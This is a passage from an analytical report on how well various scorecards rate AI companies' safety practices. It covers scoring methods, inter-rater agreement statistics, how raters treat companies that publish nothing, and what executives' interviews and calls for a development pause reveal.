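G42's third place also deserves some caution, because SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42's 38% for governance was second only to Anthropic's. Even if the scorers were fair, a company that gets drafting advice from people who think in terms of the checklist is likely to produce a document that scores well on it, whether or not its practices have also improved.

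SaferAI's scores closely follow the wording of each company's framework. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, although AI Lab Watch and the *AI Safety Index* both put Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and commits in more detail to monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count safety research and model cards. SaferAI's ranking is the better guide to which company has promised more, but it is poor evidence of which one does more for safety.

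SaferAI takes promises at face value, so a company can score well even on a bad promise. A framework earns points for setting danger thresholds even if they are so high that a model would become dangerous before reaching them, and for outside audits even if the company picks auditors with little expertise or independence. The researchers say they assess only whether commitments are present, because judging their quality would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work.

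The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 version of its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version, which the Future of Life Institute says weakened the company's commitment to pause development.

### Checking promises against disclosures: the White House study

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as red-teaming, protecting model weights, marking AI-generated content and reporting models' limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* splits them into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. A company gets 1 if its own public documents show that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

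The raters ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score through what it publishes. It also means that a company can raise its score by publishing more about what it already does, and an exposé cannot lower it.

One indicator shows how a promise becomes a score. As part of the commitment on model weights, companies agreed to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. The programme was to match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The appendix gives these results for the first four companies in alphabetical order:

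| Company | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 0 | No relevant evidence |
| Amazon | 0 | No evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models |
| Anthropic | 1 | Its safety framework indicates that an insider risk programme exists |
| Apple | 0 | No relevant evidence |

Anthropic was the only one of the 16 to get the point. The promise was for a robust programme, but Anthropic scored 1 because its own policy indicates that a programme exists. Nobody outside the company tested whether it would catch a thief. Amazon's 0 is just as hard to interpret, because the company may have a strong programme for all its staff that it has never described in connection with Nova.

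The neighbouring indicator measures whether access to the weights is limited to staff who need it, and Anthropic scored 0. Its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention model weights. One more sentence in the policy might have changed the score, even if the company's security stayed the same.

Across all 30 indicators, the average company scored 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Anthropic also scores 83% in the study's text, but the appendix shows it meeting 24 indicators, or 80%. Google's and Microsoft's totals are also higher in the text than in the appendix. The appendix figures are probably correct, because they match the published average.

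The highest and lowest average scores for a single commitment partly reflect inconsistent scoring of companies to which the commitment had little relevance. The highest, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Companies that make no such models automatically got all four points, and the seven that do make them averaged 84%. The lowest, 17%, was for protecting model weights. The researchers say this commitment made little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models, yet those companies got 0.

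The four automatic points are worth 13 percentage points, the same as Apple's total. Apple makes image models and got no points for marking their output. A company that made no audio or image models and published nothing would also have scored 13%.

The researchers also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 39% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned points on two indicators about sharing information, which accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 35-point gap. The rest may reflect members' better practices, larger policy teams, or commitments that suited their business better.

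A company could get a point for a helpful step even if it was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index*, who could consider court cases, called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Both assessments can be accurate, because Meta needed only to take any step it had promised to get the point, while the reviewers judged its record as a whole.

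The study publishes a reason for every score, which makes odd decisions easy to find. For example, Apple got 0 for reporting safety evaluations, but the reason given is that Apple does report some, including human ratings of harmful output. This may be a mistake, or the researchers may have applied a stricter standard than they explained.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch listed actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks and scored each company on public information about them. One category, planning, covered whether companies were preparing for the possibility that dangerous abilities would appear soon and that making models safe would be hard. In July 2025 Google DeepMind had 26% in this category, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%.

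Stein-Perlman (2025), the site's author, announced a rebuilt version that May in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing, conveyed a lot of real information, and had no better substitute that he knew of. One of the site's designers added that the scores helped readers find the interesting parts of a huge amount of prose.

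Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread answered. The question is fair for any scorecard that averages unlike things. SaferAI defines what 50% means on a single criterion, but an overall 34% could come from many mixtures of strong and weak passages. The designer's defence is more convincing if readers use the number to find the evidence behind it, which AI Lab Watch let them do by clicking on a score. A newspaper that prints only the ranking doesn't give readers that option.

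In AI Lab Watch's *i made a new safety scorecard*, Stein-Perlman also announced a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous abilities, which he described as approximately the only such analysis he knew of. That site was also last updated in September 2025. The *AI Safety Index* uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and adds newer papers. It also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers do the grading. Because the scorecards share this material, agreement between them is only weak confirmation of their ratings.

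### What a missing document means

The scorecards treat silent companies differently, which affects who ranks last. SaferAI gives a framework 0% for a topic it does not mention, but leaves out companies that have no published framework. Six companies, among them Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish one but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues wrote. They therefore have no score, while Cohere, which did publish a framework, came last with 8%. The White House study covers only companies that made the commitments, so a company that made none could not get a bad score.

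The *AI Safety Index* grades silent companies, but its reviewers treated silence differently. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. The absence of reports might mean that staff are content, that they are afraid to speak, or that few journalists cover the company.

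Raters may also miss a document because it isn't public. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have a framework that is available only to regulators. Even so, it has not kept the promise it made in Seoul to publish one.

Silence is hardest to interpret for Chinese companies. American companies are used to publishing voluntary commitments, and many scorecard criteria are based on that custom. In China, companies answer mainly to the state. National rules require them to register algorithms, assess security before releasing a model, and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, and prison. Even voluntary technical standards matter in practice, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.

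The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or draft laws and standards, which are common in China. It therefore gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, but does not tell them how much credit to give. Some indicators still fit Chinese companies poorly. One is whether a company has reported on its practices under a scheme set up by the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. The grading sheet lists no submission from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, with a note that they are not based in G7 countries.

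The three Chinese companies' low grades reflect more than cultural misunderstanding. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. Obeying Chinese law is therefore no substitute for a plan to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The institute says the ratings of all three largely reflect the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". The grades are a reasonable judgment of what the companies have shown the public, but they leave internal practices largely unknown. Mistral, which scored lowest of all, is French, so Chinese regulation cannot fully explain low grades.

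Raters answer the complaint that they punish silence by arguing that important safety practices ought to be public. Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices they believe companies should document. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but in their view a framework is meant to provide that accountability. The White House study argues that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose when they have made high-profile public promises and spoken in favour of transparency. Its researchers accept that publishing every detail of a company's weight security could help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

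A company's silence is a good reason to give it a low mark for accountability, because outsiders cannot hold it to a rule they have never seen, however well its staff follow it. Silence is much weaker evidence that the company has no such rule. A regulator deciding which disclosures to require can use a low score as it stands, but an engineer choosing an employer would still need to ask the people who work there.

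## Whether different raters reach the same verdict

Two research projects have published figures on how often raters of AI companies agree. In each, two people scored every company separately before discussing their scores.

### Two people, one set of documents

For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, two of the researchers each scored 16 companies on 30 indicators. Their initial scores matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. Agreement was higher for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports 85.2% agreement for the first edition, in 2023, and 85.3% for the second. The figure rose to 89.4% in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

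The average company in the White House study scored 52.3%. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would both say yes in 0.523 × 0.523 = 27% of cases and both say no in 0.477 × 0.477 = 23%, so they would agree 50.1% of the time. If both raters awarded points at about the same rate, their observed agreement of 75.6% gives a kappa of roughly (0.756 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.51.

| Scorecard | Pairs of scores | Disagreements | Agreement | Average score | Estimated kappa |
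|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 37% | 0.68 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 58% | 0.70 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 41% | 0.78 |

The assumption makes little difference to the White House figure. Even if one rater had been more generous in all 117 disagreements, kappa would be only 0.54. The index's published averages were calculated after companies had replied to their initial scores. In 2025 this stage raised the average by 9.71 points, so the raters probably began from an average of about 31%, which would put kappa nearer 0.75.

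Even 0.51 may flatter the White House raters, because some indicators were much easier to meet than others. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, and none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. On average 8.4 companies met an indicator, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose two raters knew how hard each indicator was but nothing about the companies, and awarded points at random at the right rate for each indicator. If m is the average share of companies meeting an indicator and s is the standard deviation of that share, they would agree in

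1 − 2 × (m − m² − s²) = 1 − 2 × (0.525 − 0.276 − 0.098) = 70% of cases.

Against that baseline, 75.6% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.2. That is probably too low, because the calculation uses the final scores, and the initial scores may have varied more. If the initial scores had a standard deviation of 3 companies, kappa would be 0.43. Either way, the raters were worse at telling which companies had met a given indicator than the overall percentage suggests.

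All these figures also measure agreement between colleagues. The scorers belonged to the teams that wrote the indicators, so they could draw on a shared understanding that an outsider would lack. Bommasani and colleagues mention that future editions might use scorers from outside the research team to make the results more reproducible. But the White House researchers refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so a new pair using the finished criteria might agree more often than the original pair.

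### What narrow questions gain and lose

The gap between 0.51 and 0.78 probably has a lot to do with who wrote the questions. The index team could choose questions with clear answers, while the White House researchers had to take theirs from a political text, including a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. They gave a company credit for this promise if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act, a standard only Google and Inflection met. Two careful raters could easily disagree about what counts as adequate.

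The researchers chose yes-or-no indicators partly to reduce this kind of subjectivity, though they acknowledged that such indicators are "potentially reductive". The index team tightened its criteria further in 2025. In earlier editions, it gave a point for any clear description of several of a model's abilities, even an incomplete one. It now requires a list of the abilities that the developer specifically trained for in the later stages. A developer's claim that outsiders could reproduce a test now counts only if the developer has released the code and prompts. Agreement rose by four percentage points, but the team also replaced or altered 91 of the 100 indicators and scored a different set of companies, so stricter wording may not fully explain the rise.

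Narrow rules can help raters agree without measuring much about safety. All 16 companies in the White House study got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Any two raters would agree on that point, but it can't help distinguish careful companies from careless ones because every company received it.

Another indicator measures whether a company shares information with the government. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The researchers recognised that companies also inform the government through contracts, testimony to Congress and official investigations, but chose not to count these. Two raters can apply that rule identically, but a different team could just as reasonably have counted testimony, which would have changed several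 companies' scores.

Raters agree more closely on the transparency index than on any of the other scorecards, but it measures disclosure rather than commitment to safety. In 2025 IBM scored 95 out of 100, while Anthropic and DeepSeek both fell in a middle group that averaged 36. The Future of Life Institute ranks Anthropic first and gives DeepSeek an F. These results could both be right, because a developer can be open about its data and computing power without having any plan for catastrophic risks. A question closer to commitment, such as whether managers would delay a profitable release, is much harder to turn into an item that two raters can check on a web page.

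### What disagreement does to a company's total

Unreliable indicators can still add up to a fairly reliable total, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the White House study the raters disagreed on 24.4% of scores. Suppose that each disagreement is equally likely to favour either rater's total and that disagreements are unrelated to each other. The difference between two raters' totals for one company then has a standard deviation of

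√(30 × 0.244) = 2.7 indicators, or 9 percentage points.

When the same person scores two companies, the gap between the scores is uncertain by the same amount. OpenAI met 25 indicators (83%) and Anthropic 24 (80%). Even if those totals were exactly right, a new rater working alone would have roughly a 30% chance of putting Anthropic ahead and about a one in seven chance of a tie. Meta met 20 indicators (67%), and a new rater would have about a 2% chance of putting it ahead of OpenAI. Apple met four (13%), and no plausible amount of random disagreement would bring it level with OpenAI.

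The published totals probably vary less than one person's would, because all four researchers discussed every disagreement. But disagreements may also come in clusters. The researchers say one main source of disagreement was how a commitment applied to a particular company, and one such decision can determine the scores on several indicators. The automatic points for watermarking, for example, moved some totals by 13 percentage points. The 9 points of random error are therefore a reasonable minimum to allow for when comparing totals from two separate teams.

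### Finding the evidence

Agreement rates usually don't account for differences in which documents raters find before they start rating. The two White House raters worked from the same compiled sources. Another team might have compiled different ones, since companies remove documents from their websites or bury them several pages deep.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* compared two searches for evidence about six companies that had not submitted their own reports, one by its researchers and one by an AI agent following the same rules. Per company, the agent found less than the researchers on an average of 8 of the 100 indicators and more on 13. The two searches therefore differed on about 21 indicators, while two people scoring the same evidence differed on about 11. Many of the differences in evidence would not have changed a score, and the researchers had to remove irrelevant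 material from the agent's results. Still, the researchers' own systematic search had missed relevant information about all six companies.

The agent did best on information scattered across many pages, such as policies on how customers may use a model, while the people did better when the answer was deep in a long technical document. A rater with little time may miss both kinds of information, probably more often when a company publishes a lot or in another language. The team needed a Chinese-speaking colleague for some of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's documents.

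Letting companies reply also affects their scores. In 2025 the index team sent every company its initial scores, and companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average gain was nearly 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained the most, 19. By the same calculation as before, switching between two scorers with the same file would typically change a total by only about 3 points. In 2024, when companies wrote their own reports, information they had not previously made public added an average of 14.2 points.

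A company's total on the index thus depends more on whether it takes part than on which researcher scores it. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. Open companies may be more willing to take part, but some of the difference probably comes from the process itself.

### Agreement that nobody can calculate

Outsiders cannot calculate an agreement rate for the *AI Safety Index* because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. It also does not publish how many grades went into each average. A C for a domain could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from one B, one C and one D.

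How much reviewers disagree affects how far readers can trust the gaps between overall scores. Suppose three reviewers grade each domain and their grades typically differ from the average by a full letter. If their errors are independent, the gap between two companies' overall scores has a standard error of about 0.33. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38, which would be weak evidence that another panel would rank them the same way. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is 0.69, which would be fairly good evidence. If reviewers typically differ by only half a letter, the standard error falls to 0.17 and both leads look reliable. The institute could let readers see which case applies by publishing the spread of grades for each domain, without naming the reviewers.

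Reviewers might be expected to disagree because they choose their own weights for the indicators. The institute says they diverged over how to judge companies' governance when there was little public evidence. The panel barely changed between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, with one new member joining. Similar results in the two editions therefore mostly reflect the same people holding similar opinions, which is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between separate panels.

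Stelling and colleagues have no agreement rate for independent raters either. The two researchers who reviewed the scores could see each original score and the argument for it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored without seeing them. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained, which probably removed mistakes but also the evidence of how often people would have disagreed.

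Because one person scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions, differences between dimensions may partly reflect differences between the two scorers. The ranking of companies is less vulnerable to this problem, because a severe governance scorer would lower every company's governance score without necessarily changing their order. Very small gaps between companies still mean little, however. If a second scorer had differed by 25 points, in either direction, on a fifth of the 65 criteria, and all criteria had equal weight, the gap between two companies would typically shift by about 2 points. That could reverse the order of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%), but not of Anthropic (34%) and Meta. Scores also differ by one point between two versions of the study, with Anthropic at 35% in one and 34% in the other, and Meta at 22% and 21%.

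### Comparing one scorecard with another

Comparing separate organisations is a harder test of agreement than comparing two colleagues, because each organisation chooses its own criteria and evidence. Five companies appear in both Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks and each of the three most recent editions of the *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Frameworks study | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
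|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Rank correlation with the frameworks study | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the July 2026 edition, the two rankings differ only in that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Each is one rank out, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because five companies can be ordered in only 120 ways, and 5 of those would give a correlation of at least 0.9. Fourteen of them, about 12%, would give at least 0.7, so a correlation of 0.7 could easily be luck.

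The 0.9 correlation is harder to interpret because the frameworks study dates from 2025 but matches the 2026 edition of the index better than either 2025 edition. The correlation rose because Meta overtook xAI in the index, after Meta had published a new framework and xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey. If the comparison stopped at 2025, the two rankings would agree only that Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places.

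Meta's position relative to Google DeepMind depends heavily on the rater. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind far ahead, with 20% to Meta's 5%. The other scorecard also gave Google DeepMind 20% but put the two companies level. The scorecards use different scales, so the matching 20% is a coincidence, but the companies' relative positions can still be compared.

AI Lab Watch's wider range of evidence explains much of this, though perhaps not all. When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded safety frameworks alone in July 2026, they gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, again reversing the order. Both companies had issued new frameworks that April, so the reversal may reflect changes in the documents more than changes in judgment. A gap of a third of a letter grade is also weak evidence when nobody outside the institute knows how far the reviewers differed.

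### How much of the agreement is independent

The raters agree partly because the *AI Safety Index* uses material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. If either of them overlooked a document, the index's reviewers may have overlooked it too.

The White House study and the transparency index are also related. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both, and the White House researchers modelled their scoring on the index's 2023 edition. Both tend to use yes-or-no indicators and to credit only what companies disclose because they follow the same research group's approach.

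Even raters who work independently read documents written by the same companies, so their scores could agree closely while mostly reflecting the quality of those documents. Suppose, as a simple model, that a company's score on each of two scorecards combines its real commitment, the quality of its documents (which affects both scorecards equally) and error specific to that scorecard. Suppose also that commitment and document quality are unrelated, and that error accounts for a tenth of the variation in each scorecard. The two scorecards will then have a correlation of 0.9, whether the rest of the variation comes mostly from commitment or mostly from document quality.

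| What the shared nine-tenths consists of | Correlation between scorecards | Correlation of each with real commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment only | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Half commitment, half documents | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Documents only | 0.9 | 0 |

Agreement between raters would be more convincing if it rested on evidence that companies do not write themselves. The *AI Safety Index* uses some evidence of this kind in its current harms domain, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rank in largely the same order as they do overall. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta in that domain, although Meta scores higher overall. The reviewers may also have known how each company did in other domains when they gave these grades.

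### Distinctions that survive a change of rater

Anthropic and OpenAI rank above xAI in every comparison that includes all three: the ratings of safety frameworks, each of those editions of the *AI Safety Index*, and the transparency scores, where xAI's 14 out of 100 was the joint lowest in 2025. Mistral, last in the *AI Safety Index*, was also in the bottom group for transparency. These findings come from different teams using different criteria, so they are unlikely to depend on one harsh grader.

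The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is less certain. OpenAI leads by one indicator in the White House study, and Anthropic leads by one percentage point on safety frameworks. A new scorer could easily reverse either result. The *AI Safety Index* has put Anthropic ahead by at least 0.36 in each of its last three editions, and in the 2025 transparency index Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, plus some things that OpenAI did not. On balance the evidence favours Anthropic, but no single scorecard is enough to settle the order of the two.

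Rankings in the lower half of a scorecard deserve even less trust. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave five companies scores between 0.98 and 1.17, with xAI at the top of that group. Their order could have changed if one reviewer had graded a couple of domains differently.

Google DeepMind's ranking depends mostly on whether a scorecard counts research and safety tests or only the wording of the framework, so more raters or more careful scoring would not settle it.

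## What can be learned from executives' interviews and statements

Raters such as the Future of Life Institute also use what company leaders say in interviews and testimony. Research on lie detection suggests that the strong impressions viewers may form of an executive's sincerity are very unreliable, even though watching a chief executive answer an awkward question may seem more revealing than reading a document that lawyers have edited.

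### Judging sincerity

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which people tried to distinguish lies from truths. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers, and a message lasted 52 seconds. In most experiments half the messages were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The 24,483 judges were right about 54% of the time on average.

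Participants recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Suppose a viewer first thinks an executive is equally likely to be lying or telling the truth, and then judges the executive sincere. At those rates, the chance that the executive is telling the truth rises to 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.53), or 54%. Publishing a safety framework had about the same small effect in the earlier example of 100 careful and 100 careless companies.

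*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. There is strong evidence for the second explanation. Of 158 behaviours that researchers have examined as possible signs of lying, most were unrelated to it and the rest were generally weak clues. The paper also found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). An executive who speaks fluently about AI risk may therefore come across as honest just by seeming to know the subject.

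Some of Bond and DePaulo's more detailed results bear directly on interviews with executives:

- Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard or watched the speaker. Raters who only read interviews probably lose little.
- Prepared lies were harder to detect than unprepared ones. Chief executives answer the same questions about safety many times, so they have plenty of practice.
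- People were more inclined to believe someone they were talking to than onlookers were. An interviewer's favourable impression therefore deserves some caution.
- Police officers, judges, auditors and other supposed experts did no better than other people when they judged the same messages.
- Judges who had seen the speaker before were right 56% of the time, against 52% for those who had not. Raters who have watched hours of an executive's interviews may have a similar small advantage.

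Many of these lies were trivial, while an AI executive may have billions of dollars at stake. But Bond and DePaulo note that researchers have also studied murderers' lies and deceit during criminal interrogations, and that accuracy in detecting high-stakes lies was still within a few points of 50%.

A more important limitation is that the judges had to decide on the spot and could not check anything. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. Raters can likewise compare the claims made in an interview with what the company does later.

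### Deceptive language on earnings calls

Computers might detect patterns that people miss. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) tested this on quarterly earnings calls, in which executives present a company's results and take questions. It used transcripts from September 2003 to May 2007, covering 17,150 calls with chief executives and 16,032 with chief financial officers.

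They labelled a call deceptive if the company later corrected that quarter's accounts and there were signs that the problem was serious. They used four definitions of "serious", from fairly loose to very strict. A statistical model then used each call's length and the frequency of 18 types of word, such as pronouns, anxious words and words of certainty, to estimate the probability that the call was deceptive.

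A model can fit the data used to build it well but fail on new data. To avoid this, Larcker and Zakolyukina divided the calls into ten groups, built the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. They ran this whole procedure ten times, dividing the calls differently each time.

The last two columns of the table show how often the model would rank a randomly chosen deceptive call as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing would give 50%.

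| What counts as deceptive | Share of chief executives' calls | Chief executives | Financial officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with a warning sign, such as a late filing or a change of auditor | 13.6% | 57% | 58% |
| Irregularity, or a serious type of accounting problem | 9.5% | 58% | 58% |
| Irregularity, shown for example by an official investigation or a class action | 7.9% | 60% | 60% |
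| Regulator's enforcement action over fraud or material misstatement | 1.6% | 63% | 67% |

The model did better than chance, and at least as well as models based on financial data, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Under the strictest definition of deception, the 10% of chief executives' calls that it rated most suspicious included about a quarter of the deceptive calls, but only 4% of the calls in that group were deceptive.

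Deceptive chief executives used more phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows". Adding 29 such words to a typical 2,900-word contribution was associated with roughly double the odds of deception. Deceptive chief executives also used fewer anxious words and, under the three stricter definitions of deception, used extremely positive words more often. Deceptive financial officers also said "you know" more often, but did not use more words that were extremely positive. They used more negations and, under the strictest definition, used extremely negative words more often.

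Individual clues to deception can also change with the material analyzed. In Larcker and Zakolyukina's 2010 draft, which used only the question-and-answer sessions, deceptive chief executives said "they" and "their" more often. In the published version, which added the prepared remarks, deceptive chief executives used these words less often under the strictest definition of deception, with no clear difference under the other three.

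Nobody can yet build a similar model for AI safety, because there is no equivalent of corrected accounts to show which past statements were false. Applying the accounting model to AI executives would be unwise, because it was trained on statements by people discussing figures they probably knew to be wrong, whereas many safety statements concern what a company will do. Executives could also learn to avoid the words it flags.

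### The language of companies that keep their promises

Research on sustainability is closer to the problem of AI safety because it deals with whether companies carry out their policies. In *The Grammar of Decoupling*, Crilly, Hansen and Zollo (2016) analysed 261 interviews from a study of 12 multinational companies and their external stakeholders. Companies that carried out their sustainability policies covered the same points as those that did not, but in more complex language.

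According to Crilly in *Weasel words*, a company that is not carrying out its policy tends to join goals with "and", as in "We will do well for shareholders and for the planet." A company that is carrying it out is more likely to acknowledge a conflict, for instance by saying it will protect shareholders' interests but not at the environment's expense. This difference makes sense, since people who have tried to implement a policy know where it conflicts with other goals. Crilly also treats excessive certainty and frequent use of the future tense as warning signs.

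Raters should give credit for a qualified promise when the qualification makes clear what the company will do, but not when it leaves the company free to do anything. Outsiders can tell when a company will delay from "We will delay the release until outside testers finish, unless the update fixes a security flaw", but not from "We will delay the release where appropriate". This is consistent with Stelling and colleagues, who give AI companies lower scores for qualified promises such as "may consider", because that wording is just as open-ended.

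Specialists noticed the differences in language, while generalists and people with conflicts of interest did not. Crilly gives fund managers as an example of generalists, who may have too much information to read each company's statements closely. This supports having AI specialists assess executives' statements, although a study of 12 companies in other industries is limited evidence. The study also does not show that specialists could spot such differences in a speech that a communications team had polished.

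A gap between what executives say and what their company does is not proof that anyone lied. Some researchers have treated such gaps as calculated deception, but Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted interviews at 17 multinationals and found that while some managers were "faking it", others were "muddling through" because outsiders wanted incompatible things. An AI executive might likewise promise both rapid releases and exhaustive testing, and discover only later that the company cannot do both.

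### How leaders' statements affect AI safety grades

The *AI Safety Index* has ten information-sharing indicators. One measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI and raise them with outside audiences. Another covers the company's part in shaping safety laws, including through testimony and public statements.

Acknowledging a danger is useful, since a company is unlikely to prepare for a risk that its leaders dismiss. But it doesn't commit the company to act, and a leader may also have commercial reasons to describe the company's technology as extraordinarily powerful. The indicator may also partly measure agreement with the reviewers. Axios points out that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral's leaders, whom the institute describes as the most dismissive of such risks,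 would probably score better on this indicator with a more sceptical panel.

In July 2026 the institute reported that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The reviewers' examples differ in kind:

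- OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and had a connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group.
- Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, conveyed one message in public while Google, its parent company, was "largely uncooperative on policy".
- Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill, while his company xAI stayed largely silent on most policy questions.

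These examples are better evidence than an interviewer's impression, because outsiders can check a company's position on a bill. They still need interpretation, since a careful company might oppose a safety bill it considers badly written. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if the company had opposed a rule it had previously called necessary. The Google example may reflect Hassabis's limited influence over Google's lobbying more than any insincerity on his part.

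Interviews can also bring out facts that policies omit. In June 2026, journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the institute, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. His admission suggests that Anthropic's leaders may have limited knowledge of how a major customer uses its models. It also weakens his claim about the red lines, because without knowing how the military had used the system, he was poorly placed to say that it had respected the company's limits.

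### Calls to slow down

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. According to the institute, every such call was conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms.

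The table compares these statements with Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model.

| Statement or act | Does it depend on others? | Can outsiders check it? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's endorsements | Yes, on rivals stopping too | Not yet, because the companies have not defined what would start or end a pause | Little unless governments or companies reach an agreement |
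| Hassabis's support for a pause | Yes, on the same condition | Only the words, until someone proposes an agreement | Little, and Google might not follow |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand | No | Yes, the company lost the contract | The contract |

Even a very careful company could reasonably refuse to pause unless its rivals did too, because stopping alone might let a less careful rival take the lead. But a careless company could set the same condition, just as it could sign the Superintelligence Statement. A joint pause might even benefit the leading companies by stopping competitors from catching up. Outsiders can therefore learn little from these statements about which companies are careful.

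Executives' statements about a pause could become more informative later. If governments proposed a pause on the terms these companies describe, outsiders could see which companies accepted. Before then, a company could define what test result should trigger a pause and who should decide when it ends. It could also pay for research on how to verify that rivals had stopped, or let outsiders inspect its computing facilities before its rivals do. Each of these steps would require some sacrifice from the company even if no agreement followed.

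The conditional statements are also weaker than some earlier promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. An executive who calls for a worldwide pause while loosening the company's own rule may believe that only a joint pause would work, but the company is now less bound to stop than before.

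### A sincere executive may not get their way

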